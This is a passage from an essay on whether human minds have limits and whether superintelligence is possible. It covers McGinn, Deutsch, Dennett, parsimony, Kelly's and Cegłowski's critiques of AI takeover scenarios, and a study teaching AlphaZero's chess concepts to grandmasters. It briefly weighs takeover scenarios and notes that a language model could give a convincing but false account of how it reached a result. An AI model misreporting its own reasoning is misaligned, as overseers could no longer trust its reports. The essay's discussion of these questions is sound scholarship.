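The philosopher Colin McGinn made the case for one particular limit in *Can We Solve the Mind–Body Problem?*, published in 1989. He introduced the term cognitive closure for a mind's permanent inability to form a concept. A property closed to a rat may be open to a monkey, he wrote, and one closed to a monkey may be open to us. He argued that people are closed to whatever property of the brain produces consciousness:

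1. Some natural property of the brain is responsible for consciousness.
2. Introspection shows people their own experiences but tells them nothing about how the brain produces them.
3. Perception shows people the brain but never the experiences. Looking at it more closely, or with better instruments, only reveals more physical parts.
4. Scientists form new concepts to explain what they observe, by extending concepts they already have. To explain what they observe of the brain, they need only more physical concepts, so they will never arrive at the missing property.

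McGinn began by rejecting supernatural explanations of consciousness. He thought it seems miraculous only because people can't see the natural link between it and the brain, and that a mind with different concepts might find it unremarkable. He therefore held the second claim without the first.

The fourth step is the most doubtful. Physicists have formed concepts, such as the curvature of space-time, that differ greatly from anything they can see. McGinn has to say that these concepts are still extensions of perception, but that no concept of the missing property could be formed this way. It is hard to know in advance how far concepts can be extended.

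Deutsch and Pinker disagreed about a version of McGinn's problem. Deutsch described replacing a brain's neurons one at a time with silicon chips that do the same job. He argued that if the person's experiences faded while the computation stayed the same, experience would have to be something additional to the physical world. Pinker replied that experience might depend on the stuff the brain is made of, and that no observer could tell whether it had faded. He doubted the question could ever be settled and expected people to still be debating it in 100 years, and Deutsch said that AGIs might be taking part by then.

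### Tools, metaphors and working together

The philosopher Daniel Dennett rejected closure in *Darwin's Dangerous Idea* (1995). He pointed out that a monkey that can't understand electrons can't understand questions about them either, so it isn't baffled. People are baffled by consciousness and free will, which shows that they have at least grasped the questions. This argument counts against McGinn, who named a problem that people can state, but less against Rees, who suggested that people might not even be aware of the concepts they lack.

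Dennett also argued from people's ability to understand an unlimited number of sentences. Among all possible books of up to 500 pages written in short English sentences, one must be the best account of consciousness. If people can read every sentence in it, he asked, why couldn't they understand the book?

Understanding each sentence of a text isn't always enough to understand the whole. A bright ten-year-old might follow every sentence of a judge's ruling on pension law and still not know what the judge had decided. Even the best of those books might be poor if the subject needs a concept that no English definition can convey. Dennett could answer that a good book would teach the missing concept first, as textbooks do, but whether a book could always do this is the original question.

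The philosophers Maarten Boudry and Michael Vlerick and the physicist Taner Edis gave a more developed reply in *The End of Science?* (2020). They distinguish representing part of the world accurately from grasping that representation intuitively. Nobody can picture a particle that takes two routes at once, but physicists can write down the theory, calculate with it and find out when it is wrong. Limits on what people can imagine therefore don't necessarily limit science.

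Boudry, Vlerick and Edis also distinguish what an unaided brain can do from what it can do with support. People use writing to extend their memory, instruments to detect what they can't see, and metaphors to approach unfamiliar subjects through familiar ones, as when physicists first described light as a wave. They also divide work among specialists. These aids can build on one another, so there is no fixed list of what people can achieve with them. Boudry, Vlerick and Edis conclude that anyone who calls something a permanent mystery should have to show that no possible combination of tools would bring people closer to solving it.

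That is a reasonable demand to make of someone who wants scientists to stop working on consciousness. But nobody can survey every possible tool, so nobody could meet the demand, and a failure to meet it is not evidence that human understanding has no limits. Chimpanzees also use tools and learn from one another, but this has not brought them closer to understanding quantum theory, because tools help only someone who can form an idea of what to do with them.

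A group can also understand something that none of its members fully understands. No single scientist knows every part of a modern climate model, because different specialists wrote the parts on oceans, clouds and ice, but together they can explain and correct all of it. If a group's understanding counts, human understanding reaches much further than any one person's, though it is then less clear what else should count. Fourmilab's review says that people can explain everything by persisting or by building the necessary tools, and it lists "our own intellectually transcendent descendents" among the possible tools. Rees could agree with all of that, since he expects post-human minds to understand things that people can't.

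### Testing the chimpanzee analogy

Rees's comparison relies on the kinship between humans and chimpanzees, which descend from the same ancestors and have brains that evolved to help them survive and reproduce. Every other species has things it can't understand, so it would be a remarkable coincidence if the first species able to do physics could understand everything.

Deutsch thinks it is no coincidence that a species able to do physics can also understand everything, because both abilities depend on crossing the same threshold. Some species had to cross it first, and only a species that had crossed it could wonder about its own limits. But if there is a second threshold, a species that had crossed only the first could also wonder about its limits.

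Deutsch's evidence for a threshold is that animals do clever things without explaining anything. Patel described a cat that climbs on to a countertop and jumps at a door handle, though it has never seen another cat do so. This looks like forming a theory and testing it. Deutsch replied that a wolf chasing a rabbit also meets a pattern of trees it has never seen, and that its genes contain a program sophisticated enough to deal with them. The program that lets a cat jump on to a branch could make it jump at a handle. He said a wolf can act out a more complicated sequence of events than people describe in a campfire story, but it can't tell the story. He regards telling a story as the same kind of activity as forming an explanation.

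In his 2019 essay, Deutsch distinguishes our ancestors from living apes by their ability to imitate complicated new behaviour. He says that no living ape can do this, whereas our ancestors could before modern humans evolved. To copy someone lighting a fire by cutting a groove in a piece of wood and filling it with kindling, for example, a learner has to work out what each action is for.

The difference between people and chimpanzees may be less sharp than Deutsch suggests. Chimpanzees in Senegal break off branches, trim them and sometimes sharpen the tips with their teeth before stabbing at bush babies in tree holes. They may understand what some of these steps are for, even if they are much worse than people at passing inventions on. If so, a large part of the gap between the species could come from the knowledge that people accumulate over generations. That would weaken both the case for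 Deutsch's threshold and Rees's analogy, because people and chimpanzees would differ less in what each brain can understand by itself.

Patel saw a more serious difficulty. If the cat has a limited form of creativity, limited creativity is possible, and human creativity might be limited too. Deutsch therefore has to deny that the cat has any. But even if he is right about cats, human creativity might still be limited.

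Deutsch believes that for hundreds of thousands of years people could create explanations but made almost no progress, because their cultures suppressed new ideas. An alien who watched them for 1,000 years could easily have concluded that they would never understand astronomy. If Deutsch is right, a long failure to explain consciousness is weak evidence that people can't explain it. But by the same reasoning, it is hard to tell from animals' behaviour alone that they can't create explanations.

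The analogy therefore shows that minds can have limits they don't notice and that closely related species can have different limits, but it can't show whether humans have such limits.

### Deutsch on language models and quantum gravity

Deutsch told Pinker that he saw no sign of AGI, though he expects it to arrive one day and likes using ChatGPT. He told The Spectator Australia that large language models are not the way to achieve it. He gives a reason in his 2019 essay, where he says that programmers have improved chess programs by focusing them ever more narrowly on moves that lead towards a fixed goal, while an AGI could also lose interest, invent a new game or refuse to play.

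On 24 September 2025, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, asked Deutsch what would change his mind. Altman was on stage at the Berlin headquarters of the media company Axel Springer. According to TelecomLive's *'Would that be enough to convince you'*, Mathias Döpfner, the company's publisher, asked Altman about his favourite book, Deutsch's *The Beginning of Infinity*, and then surprised him by bringing Deutsch in live from Oxford.

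Altman imagined a future model, GPT-8, that worked out quantum gravity, a theory that would reconcile Einstein's account of gravity with quantum mechanics. The model could also tell the story of how it did it, which problems it was thinking about and why it decided to work on them, according to Windows Central's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman says GPT-8 will be true AGI...*. When Altman asked whether that would be enough, Deutsch answered, "I think it would, yes," as SlashGear's *OpenAI CEO Questions Whether This Is The Ultimate Test For True AGI* reports.

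Deutsch cares more about the story than the equations. The Decoder's *Physicist David Deutsch argues that true general intelligence starts with having your own story* quotes him as saying that human thinking "is primarily about choosing motivations" and not about turning prompts into output. His view also answers Windows Central's objection that a model could solve quantum gravity without mastering a wide range of other subjects. Deutsch isn't looking for a wide range of skills, and if the ability to create explanations has no degrees, one clear case of it is enough.

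But a language model could produce a convincing story that had little to do with how it reached its answer, because it has learned from many scientists' accounts of their discoveries. Deutsch has long argued that getting better at pretending to think is not progress towards thinking. To apply his test, someone would have to compare the story with records of the model's work, such as the theories it tried and dropped, and establish who chose the problem.

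The physicist Venkatesa Chandrasekaran, who works at OpenAI and has links to Stanford University, tried something like this in autumn 2026. He released a preprint claiming substantial progress towards uniting the two theories. He said he had worked intensively with OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra and used about 400 million tokens, the small units of text that such models process. The Polish newspaper report *Naukowcy łamali sobie głowę niemal 100 lat. „Ostateczny Święty Graal fizyki” odnaleziony*, published by Rzeczpospolita, says the calculation gives a finite answer for a process involving two gravitons, the hypothetical particles of gravity, where the traditional approximation gives infinity.

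Other researchers quickly rejected the larger claim. The physicist Jonathan Oppenheim wrote that the work did not come close to a quantum theory of gravity and solved none of the serious problems. The mathematician Peter Woit called it worthless and a publicity stunt. The physicist Nirmalya Kajuri, however, was impressed that it contained calculations that would once have taken years. Even if the work had succeeded, it would not have met the condition Deutsch accepted, because a physicist led the project and the published account of it was his.

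Science 2.0's *AI Cannot "Solve" Quantum Gravity Or All Of Physics* (2026) raises the further problem that no theory of nature is settled until experiments support it. Einstein's theory gave the right figure for a known oddity in Mercury's orbit, but physicists wanted a new prediction, and an eclipse in 1919 let them check how far starlight bends as it passes the Sun. A test of quantum gravity could take much longer. But Deutsch needn't wait for such a test before deciding whether a model can think, because Einstein was creating explanations before the eclipse, and would have been even if the starlight had proved him wrong.

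Altman's test couldn't identify a mind that understands things humans can't, because a model passes only if people can follow its story. If physicists still couldn't follow a successful theory after years of lessons, the explanation might be beyond human understanding, but the teaching might also just be bad, or the theory might be a formula that works with no explanation behind it.

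## Whether minds beyond ours are an unnecessary or mystical assumption

A sceptic may see no reason to believe in minds with greater reach than ours, even if nobody can prove them impossible. Such a mind would explain nothing anyone has observed, and some critics think the belief owes more to religion than to science.

### The argument from parsimony

The best-known version of Occam's razor, the principle of parsimony, is that entities are not to be multiplied beyond necessity. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article *Simplicity* explains that philosophers now treat it as the rule that, when two theories are otherwise equally good, it is rational to prefer the one that assumes less. The eighteenth-century chemist Antoine Lavoisier applied the rule to phlogiston, a substance chemists thought escaped from burning materials. He argued that if chemists could explain everything without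 phlogiston, it almost certainly didn't exist.

Someone who accepts Deutsch's view of people could reason about minds in the same way:

1. People have one kind of general intelligence, the ability to create explanations.
2. Together with differences in speed, memory, knowledge and interests, this ability accounts for every intellectual achievement anyone has observed.
3. A further kind of intelligence above it would therefore explain nothing.
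4. Other things being equal, nobody should believe in a kind of thing that explains nothing.

The parsimony argument is harder to answer than Deutsch's own charge that a limit on human understanding would be supernatural. An opponent can answer that charge by describing a limit with a natural cause. To answer the parsimony argument, the opponent needs evidence that such a limit exists, not just that it is conceivable.

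### More things and more kinds of thing

In *Counterfactuals* (1973), the philosopher David Lewis distinguished between assuming more kinds of thing and assuming more things of one kind. He objected only to extra kinds, and saw "no presumption whatever in favour of quantitative parsimony", which means assuming fewer individual things. Lewis believed in countless possible worlds besides our own, and defended them partly by saying they were more things of a kind everyone already accepts.

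Nolan (1997) argues in *Quantitative Parsimony* that the number of things a theory proposes matters, as well as the number of kinds. In the 1920s and 1930s, physicists found that some radioactive atoms lost more energy than the electrons they gave off carried away. Wolfgang Pauli suggested that an undetected particle, later named the neutrino, carried the rest. Two particles with half the missing energy each, or seventeen million with a tiny share each, would have explained the measurements equally well. All these theories add one new kind of particle, but it would have been absurd to propose seventeen million particles without a special reason.

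Amedeo Avogadro made a similar choice in chemistry. Two litres of hydrogen and one of oxygen make two litres of steam, so each oxygen molecule must split in half. Avogadro supposed that the molecule had two atoms, although any even number would also have fitted the facts.

In Nolan's examples, each extra particle supplies part of the missing energy, so none is idle. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests why fewer particles are still better. The neutrino also had to account for a missing half unit of spin, a property of particles. If there had been ten neutrinos, each would have had a spin of one twentieth, and physicists would have needed to explain why no experiment had ever found a spin of one twentieth missing. With one neutrino, they could explain this by saying that no particles with that spin exist.

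### Explaining facts and ruling out possibilities

People who think superintelligence is possible aren't using it to explain anything that has already happened. Pauli, by contrast, assumed a particle to explain a measurement. Similarly, if an unsigned proof of a famous conjecture appeared online, someone might assume a group of superhuman minds to explain it, but that would be extravagant when one talented mathematician could have written it. In 1850, nobody needed aeroplanes to explain what they saw in the sky, which was a good reason to believe that there were no aeroplanes, but not that nobody could ever build one.

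The philosopher Elliott Sober distinguishes two razors for cases where there is no evidence that something exists. Under the agnostic razor, people should not assert that it exists, while under the atheistic razor they should deny that it does. Probability theory directly supports only the agnostic razor, because adding a claim never makes a theory more probable, whether the claim is that greater minds are possible or that they are not. Suppose someone is 90 per cent confident that people have the kind of general intelligence Deutsch describes, and thinks that, if so, there is a 70 per cent chance that a further kind is possible. The probability that Deutsch is right about people and a further kind is possible is then 63 per cent, and the probability that he is right about people and no further kind is possible is 27 per cent. Both are lower than the 90 per cent probability that he is right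 about people.

It is also a mistake to infer that something exists because nothing forbids it. In 1931 the physicist Paul Dirac showed that quantum mechanics permits magnetic monopoles, which would be isolated north or south poles, and added that it would be surprising if none existed. One critic compared this reasoning to eighteenth-century arguments for mermaids. Nobody has yet confirmed a monopole. Similarly, the possibility of minds greater than ours is not evidence that any exist or that anyone will build one.

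Sober also argues that a preference for fewer causes is reasonable only given relevant background knowledge. Suppose a patient has a cough and a rash. A single disease could explain both, but only one person in 10,000 has it. If one person in 20 has a cold and one in 20 has an allergic rash, independently of each other, then one in 400 has both, so the explanation with two causes is 25 times as likely. Doctors know roughly how common these conditions are, but nobody knows how often a universe like ours permits more than one kind of general intelligence.

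The philosopher Marc Lange reports that Sober found many parsimony arguments in philosophy weaker than those in science, and that Michael Huemer thought ontological simplicity was typically not evidence for a philosophical theory. These doubts apply to the argument about minds, which has no equivalent of the energy measurements that led Pauli to propose the neutrino.

### When a greater mind would be a new kind of thing

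A machine that thought like a person but a thousand times faster would add no new kind of thing to the world, and neither would a million copies of it. Nor would a machine with an unfamiliar mix of strengths, or one with strange concepts that people could learn. By Lewis's standard, then, the parsimony argument applies, if at all, only to a mind with concepts that people could never learn.

The number of kinds of thing a theory assumes depends on how one divides up the world. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that a new kind of matter would need far more evidence than a new sub-species of spider. An untranslatable mind is more like the new spider, because it could run on ordinary computer chips. Dualists, by contrast, add a second basic kind to the world, because they think minds are something over and above physical things. Believing in superintelligence would be extravagant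 in that way only if a superintelligence needed something non-physical.

Kelly calls superhuman AI a myth, but the list of possible minds he published on The Technium includes one that uses quantum computing and has a logic people can't understand. He evidently doesn't regard such a mind as supernatural.

Parsimony about kinds also causes trouble for Deutsch, because he already holds that people differ in kind from other animals. Someone who thought that all minds differ only in degree would assume fewer kinds than he does. Deutsch can answer that the extra kind is necessary, since no animal develops theories. Walter of Chatton, a contemporary of Ockham, defended the principle behind this answer, that if three things aren't enough to make a statement true, one should add a fourth. But the principle also means that parsimony can't fix the number of kinds in advance. If someone found an achievement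 that human intelligence could not account for, however fast or well informed it was, a third kind would be as legitimate as the second.

### Whether the human level is a ceiling

A sceptic who says that minds cannot go beyond ours is also assuming that the limit lies at the human level. A 2025 essay on the blog Deep Dish, about why its author no longer expects AI to destroy humanity, lists the absence of such a ceiling among the central premises of people who do. Maciej Cegłowski, a web developer and a critic of those people, grants this premise in the 2016 talk *Superintelligence: The Idea That Eats Smart People*. Cegłowski compares intelligence to speed. Someone who saw a cheetah before the industrial age might have thought that nothing could go faster. A motorcycle can, but evolution had no direct route to one and had to produce people first. Cegłowski thinks intelligence probably has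 some natural limit, which might be twice the human level or sixty thousand times.

Bostrom gives an evolutionary reason for thinking that we are well below the limit on intelligence. In *Superintelligence* (quoted in organism.earth's *All quotes from Nick Bostrom's*), he calls people "the stupidest possible biological species capable of starting a technological civilization". He says we filled that role because we got there first, not because we are the best possible species for it.

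If a species needs a certain level of intelligence to start a civilisation, and evolution raises intelligence gradually over millions of years, the first species to reach that level will be only slightly above it when it starts building cities. If our ancestors took six million years to get from the last ancestor we share with chimpanzees to the first farms, the 12,000 years since then are 1/500 of that time, which is little time for intelligence to rise further. It would be a strange coincidence if the lowest level sufficient for civilisation were also the highest level possible for any mind.

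Deutsch can reply that Bostrom's argument depends on intelligence coming in degrees. If the ability to create explanations does not come in degrees, the first species to acquire it acquired all of it, just as the first people to use Indian numerals could write any whole number. Bostrom's argument would then show only that people may be the slowest and most forgetful beings that can create explanations, which Deutsch could accept.

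Deutsch's case for a limit on what minds can understand is therefore only as good as his case for universality. A commenter on *David Deutsch on Universal Explainers and AI* objects that people can't wipe and reload their brains, so some fixed feature of the brain might constrain them permanently. Extra memory would not remove such a constraint.

Kelly goes further on The Technium and asks why people couldn't already be at the maximum. He argues that temperature, speed, space and time are all finite, so reason probably is too. Cosmologists don't know whether space is finite. Even where there is a limit, it may be far away. The speed of light, for example, is ten million times a cheetah's running speed of about 30 metres per second. Kelly also says that a squirrel can remember the locations of several thousand acorns, which is evidence that humans are not at the maximum in every ability.

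Cegłowski suggests another possible reason for a ceiling. Human intelligence might be a trade-off, because anything much cleverer might sink into despair or spend all its time in contemplation. That would limit what a mind achieved without limiting what it could understand. He offers the idea only as something nobody has ruled out.

In one sense, a ceiling at the human level is the less simple assumption. Statisticians usually measure a model's simplicity by how many values they have to adjust to fit the data. A line that rises and then levels off needs one more value than a line that keeps rising, for the height at which it levels off. Statisticians accept the extra value if it makes the model fit much better. To justify the ceiling, a sceptic would similarly need evidence that abilities level off at the human level, not just the reasonable expectation that they level off somewhere.

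### Kelly's five assumptions

Kelly's essay *The Myth of a Superhuman AI* (2017) is about a scenario in which AI soon becomes so much smarter than people that it takes all our jobs and resources and we go extinct. On The Technium, he lists five assumptions behind this scenario and opposes each with what he calls a heresy.

| Assumption behind the scenario | Kelly's alternative |
|---|---|
| AI is already getting smarter than us, at an exponential rate | Intelligence has many dimensions, so "smarter than humans" is meaningless |
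| We will make AI into a general-purpose intelligence like our own | Humans don't have general-purpose minds, and AIs won't either |
| We can make human intelligence in silicon | Cost will limit the emulation of human thinking |
| Intelligence can expand without limit | No dimension of intelligence is infinite |
| An exploding superintelligence could solve most of our problems | Intelligence is only one factor in progress |

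Kelly compares the idea of a scale of intelligence to the old picture of evolution as a ladder with humans at the top. Biologists now draw a branching tree on which every living species, including bacteria, has been evolving for the same length of time. He says that nobody can put a parrot, a dolphin, an octopus and a gorilla in the correct order of intelligence. He is probably right, but as in Alexander's comparison with physical strength, one mind can be clearly more intelligent than another even if not all minds can be ranked.

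Kelly also wrote that there was no evidence of exponential growth in intelligence, however one measured it. The futurist Ray Kurzweil told him that AI advances by levels, and that each further level takes exponentially more computing and more complex methods. Kelly took this to mean that effort was growing exponentially but results were not. At least one measure now shows such growth. METR, which tests AI models, looks at the tasks a model can complete half the time and measures how long they take a skilled person. *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) estimated that this length had doubled every 89 days since 2024. Deep Dish's *Highlights From the Comments on AI Doom*, discussing an earlier METR report, noted that the test tasks differ systematically from real ones and that AI did worse on messier tasks, though it was improving on those too.

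Kelly argues against general-purpose minds on the grounds that engineers can never optimise everything at once. A Swiss army knife, for example, does many jobs tolerably and none very well. After two centuries of industry, machines as a group beat people at running, lifting and cutting, yet no single machine beats an average person at everything physical. This is his most relevant argument against Bostrom's superintelligence, but it has the same weakness as Hoel's argument, because a generalist need only do better than people, which doesn't require optimising everything.

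Kelly and Deutsch agree that all universal computers are equivalent if one ignores time and memory. But Kelly argues that, in practice, different materials suit different kinds of thinking, so fast and very humanlike thought might need something close to living brain tissue rather than silicon. Because a person can be made in nine months, he says, the closer engineers came to using such tissue, the cheaper it would be to make a person instead. This is a reason to expect AI to be unlike people, but it could still surpass them.

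Finally, he criticizes what he calls thinkism, the belief that only a lack of thinking holds back progress. Biologists studying how cells age would still have to wait for the cells to age, and physicists a thousand times cleverer than today's would still need a particle collider. Simulations can help, but they run faster than reality only because they leave something out.

This is a strong argument against instant discoveries, but it doesn't show how large the remaining advantage would be. In a podcast transcribed on the blog Deep Dish, the two hosts disagree about whether AI would have much of an advantage over people with computers. The blog's author thinks it would, because an AI that knew every book could think productively for a long time before it needed new data. History offers some support for this. Gregor Mendel published his experiments on peas in 1866, but biologists mostly overlooked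 them until 1900. A reader who could take in everything might have recognized their importance 34 years earlier, without any new experiments.

Most of the five assumptions aren't part of Bostrom's definition of superintelligence. An AI could improve slowly, think quite unlike a person, stop at some finite level and wait years for the results of medical trials, and still be far better than people in virtually all domains. Kelly has good arguments against a sudden takeover by an almost unlimited mind, but fewer against the possibility of a mind greater than ours.

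He concludes that expecting a takeover is closer to religion than to science if it rests on five assumptions without evidence. He compares the believers to the cargo cults of the Pacific, whose members prayed for the return of aircraft that had brought supplies during the Second World War. But he says that he could be wrong and that the chance of some kind of AI singularity is greater than zero. He likens it to an asteroid strike, which is worth some preparation but shouldn't govern city planning. He also agrees that engineers should try to give AI values that match ours. He therefore uses "myth" to mean a prediction that is attractive but unlikely, not impossible.

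### Cegłowski's inside and outside arguments

Cegłowski begins his talk with the physicists at Los Alamos, who checked before the first atomic test that the explosion would not set the atmosphere on fire. They could trust their answer because they understood nuclear reactions fairly well. He then sets out six premises that he thinks a similar runaway reaction in AI requires:

- Thinking minds exist.
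- The brain is an ordinary arrangement of matter, though an extremely complicated one.
- Many kinds of mind are possible, and no physical law caps intelligence at the human level.
- Computers can still become much smaller and faster.
- An artificial mind would work and redesign itself on the timescale of electronics.
- It would want to improve itself, whatever its other goals were.

The second premise in Cegłowski's account of the case for superintelligence denies that there is anything supernatural about minds, which bears on the charge of mysticism. He remarks that a very religious person might reject this premise, believing that a brain needs a soul.

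He uses the term "inside arguments" for his objections to the reasoning itself, and many of them are about power. Stephen Hawking could not have persuaded a cat to enter a carrier, however well he understood cats. In the 1930s, Australian soldiers with machine guns failed to defeat emus. Intel's best chip designers, stranded on a desert island, would need centuries to make a microchip, because much of what we call intelligence belongs to a civilisation rather than to one person.

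These examples show that a cleverer mind doesn't always get its way, and that it needs tools and other people. They are less reassuring about a mind that has both, because people put cats into carriers every day using food, gloves and patience, and Australian farmers later had more success against emus with bounties and fences. None of the examples suggests that a greater mind could not exist.

Cegłowski also argues that an AI would need a long childhood among people before it became intelligent. Language models have since learned a great deal from text without anything like a childhood, although they still lack much of what children learn from moving around in the world.

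In his outside arguments, he sets aside the reasoning and looks at the people who believe it. He imagines visitors in strange robes who give an irrefutable case that a UFO is coming in two years, though everything in one's experience suggests they are a cult. He finds similar warning signs in the fear of superintelligence, which he calls "Religion 2.0". He says its followers expect to build a god instead of worshipping an existing one. Their machine would be all-knowing, all-powerful and either benevolent or devilish, and they see an urgent need for action and money. He counts four promises of immortality, including a machine that resurrects the dead as simulations.

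Matthew Gray replied to Cegłowski's talk for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group that works on the dangers of advanced AI. His *Response to Cegłowski on superintelligence* (2017) addresses the inside arguments and then how people conduct such discussions. The comparison with religion is still popular, and Boing Boing's *Is the AI apocalypse a religion in disguise?* (2026) presented the talk to new readers nearly ten years after Cegłowski gave it.

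### What a resemblance to religion shows

Deep Dish rejects much of the same scenario, but its author is embarrassed by fellow sceptics who object that technologists have reinvented religion. He calls this Bulverism, C. S. Lewis's term for explaining why someone holds a belief instead of showing that it is false. People may want a superintelligence because they fear death, but that doesn't affect whether anyone could build one.

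A scientific theory can resemble a religious idea and still be right. Georges Lemaître, who proposed in 1931 that the universe began in an extremely dense state, was a Catholic priest, and some physicists disliked his theory partly because it sounded like the creation story. Astronomers later found strong evidence for it. Cegłowski himself says that if someone sent a modern chemistry textbook back to the alchemists, it would be hard to keep radioactivity and atomic energy from sounding mystical to them.

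The resemblance can still be weak evidence for someone who can't judge the arguments. Suppose that 10 per cent of bold predictions about technology come true, and that religious-looking movements form around 30 per cent of the false ones and 20 per cent of the true ones. If such a movement has formed around a prediction, the chance that it is true falls from 10 per cent to about 7. Cegłowski's outside view is reasonable to that extent, especially for people who know from experience that clever arguments easily persuade them. But the resemblance adds little for someone who has examined the premises, and it doesn't show which premise is false.

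If resemblance to religion counted heavily against a view, it would also count against Deutsch's. He thinks people are unique among animals and can make progress without end, and a hostile critic could easily find religious themes in that. Deutsch's and Bostrom's arguments both deserve an answer regardless of any such resemblance.

### Versions that depend on something unexplained

A machine that thinks faster than people or has more memory involves nothing mysterious. A machine that is better than people in virtually all domains is a larger step, because nobody can yet say in detail how to build one, but the idea requires only better designs for ordinary physical systems. Similarly, an engineer can think a better battery is possible without knowing how to make one or assuming anything supernatural.

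Deutsch's complaint about bad explanations is justified, however, when someone expects thought alone to give unlimited power. In the most extreme scenarios that Deep Dish describes, clouds of tiny robots dissolve everyone within hours of the first human-level AI. The description leaves out how the machine would get the laboratory results, materials and factories it needs in that time. Saying that it is clever enough to find a way is a bad explanation in Deutsch's sense, because the same words would explain any feat.

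Some tasks are impossible at any level of intelligence because the necessary information is missing. A person asked to name the top card of a well-shuffled pack will be right once in 52 attempts on average. If nobody has looked and the shuffling left no trace, a superintelligence will do no better. Intelligence improves prediction only as far as the available evidence allows, so a mind that could know everything by thinking would indeed be close to magic.

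An intelligence explosion that accelerated forever would also have to overcome physical limits. Supporters who expect a rapid rise that eventually stops avoid that problem, but they still have to answer Thorstad's objection to the growth assumptions.

Deep Dish calls superintelligence incoherent for Deutsch's reasons. But the follow-up essay concedes that thinking at a fraction of the speed of light might make an AI "a categorically different kind of being", and moves slightly closer to those who fear catastrophe. Deep Dish therefore rejects only the idea of a superintelligence with greater reach than human minds.

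A superintelligence could have thoughts we can't imagine without being supernatural, because the structure of the human mind could limit what we can think, as Fodor and Chomsky argued. But this possibility alone is no reason to expect that a superintelligence would have such thoughts.

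## Whether people can learn what superhuman systems discover

If people are universal explainers, as Deutsch claims, they should be able to learn anything an AI system discovers, given good teaching and enough time. Chess, Go and mathematics are good places to look for evidence, because machines have found things there that people had missed, and there are fairly reliable ways to tell whether a move or a proof works.

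### Teaching AlphaZero's ideas to grandmasters

Chess programs have been stronger than the best human players for decades, but players have mostly used them to look up the best move in a position. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues tried to extract more general ideas from the program AlphaZero and teach them to people. They later published the work in a journal as *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025). Google DeepMind had trained AlphaZero by having it play against itself, without any human games. Its neural network judges positions and suggests moves, and a search procedure explores how the game might continue.

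Some of what such networks learn is familiar. In *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022) found many close matches between human chess concepts and patterns of activity in AlphaZero's network. But a network processes a position in a series of layers, and the later layers may be less familiar. In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) studied another network of grandmaster strength. They could detect human concepts such as control of the centre with up to 85 per cent accuracy in the early layers, but only 50 to 65 per cent in the later ones.

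Schut and colleagues also concentrated on late layers. They fed AlphaZero's network more than 17,000 positions and counted the independent patterns of activity these produced. In one late layer, positions from grandmasters' games produced 7,857 patterns, while those from AlphaZero's own games produced 8,269. AlphaZero's games seemed to contain something that human games lacked, though not necessarily anything useful.

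To find specific ideas, the researchers treated a concept as a set of weights on the network's artificial neurons. Suppose a network has two neurons, and their activity is 0.9 and 0.4 in the continuation AlphaZero chooses but 0.2 and 0.4 in one it rejects. A concept with all its weight on the first neuron separates the two continuations, and weight on the second would add nothing. The researchers looked for weights that separated the chosen continuation from the rejected one at every move, using as few neurons as possible. They used positions in which two versions of AlphaZero preferred different moves. The stronger version was rated 75 points higher, enough to score about 61 per cent against the weaker, so these positions were likely to involve ideas AlphaZero had learned late in its training.

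This produced many candidate concepts, which the researchers put through two filters. The first tested whether a concept could be taught. They took an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the final version in fewer than a fifth of the positions illustrating a concept. They trained this "student" on some of those positions and tested it on others, to see whether it learned more than it would from random positions in AlphaZero's games. This filter removed 97.6 per cent of the candidates.

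The second filter tested for novelty. The researchers tried to rebuild each remaining concept from the patterns in human games and then from those in AlphaZero's games, and kept it only if AlphaZero's patterns always gave the closer match. This removed 27.1 per cent of the concepts that had passed the first filter. Fewer than 1.8 per cent of the original candidates passed both.

Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then tried to learn 13 of these concepts. Each worked on three or four concepts without being told what they were. They first attempted four puzzles per concept, then studied the same puzzles alongside AlphaZero's continuations, and finally attempted new puzzles based on the same concepts.

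| Grandmaster | Solved before studying | Solved afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| All four | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

In one puzzle, a grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural square near the centre. AlphaZero first used the bishop to provoke Black into advancing a pawn, then retreated it to the same square. The advanced pawn left Black's king slightly exposed, which later let White give up the queen for a knight and a bishop and still come out ahead. Without the pawn move, the same sacrifice would have lost. Before studying AlphaZero's play, the grandmaster solved none of the four puzzles for this concept; afterwards, he or she solved two of four new ones.

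Scores rose on eight concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two. Four puzzles per concept are too few to show that the grandmasters couldn't learn the five concepts on which their scores didn't rise. Even if every concept had been equally easy to learn, with the chance of solving a puzzle rising from 25 to 47 per cent for each, we would expect luck alone to leave about three scores unchanged and lower about two.

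The overall improvement is also uncertain. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error of 0.12. If each concept counts as one observation, their results imply a standard error of at least 0.3, though the gain would still be more than twice the standard error. The study also had no comparison group of grandmasters who studied random AlphaZero positions, although it made that comparison for the student network, so some of the grandmasters' improvement may have come from learning to expect strange moves. Schut and colleagues accept this possibility, but point out that players this strong already look for moves that aren't obvious.

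### What the teachability filter leaves out

Even if all the improvement was real, the study can't show that people could learn everything AlphaZero uses, because the first filter selected concepts that could be learned quickly. A concept that took a million examples to learn, or that made sense only in combination with fifty others, would probably have been removed before any grandmaster saw it.

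The rejected candidates also aren't evidence of ideas that people can't learn, because many were probably already familiar or applied to only one position. The student was an earlier version of the same network, so a concept that passed the filter could still have been too difficult for a person. The study therefore shows that people can probably learn some of the ideas that make a superhuman program strong, but it doesn't show what share.

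Deutsch could add that AlphaZero had no explanations to teach. It supplied good moves, and the grandmasters had to guess the reasons for them. Schut and colleagues found the concepts difficult to put into words without oversimplifying them, and they say it isn't immediately clear what two puzzles for the same concept have in common. The grandmasters may have learned to recognise a type of position without being able to explain why the moves work.

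### Go players after AlphaGo

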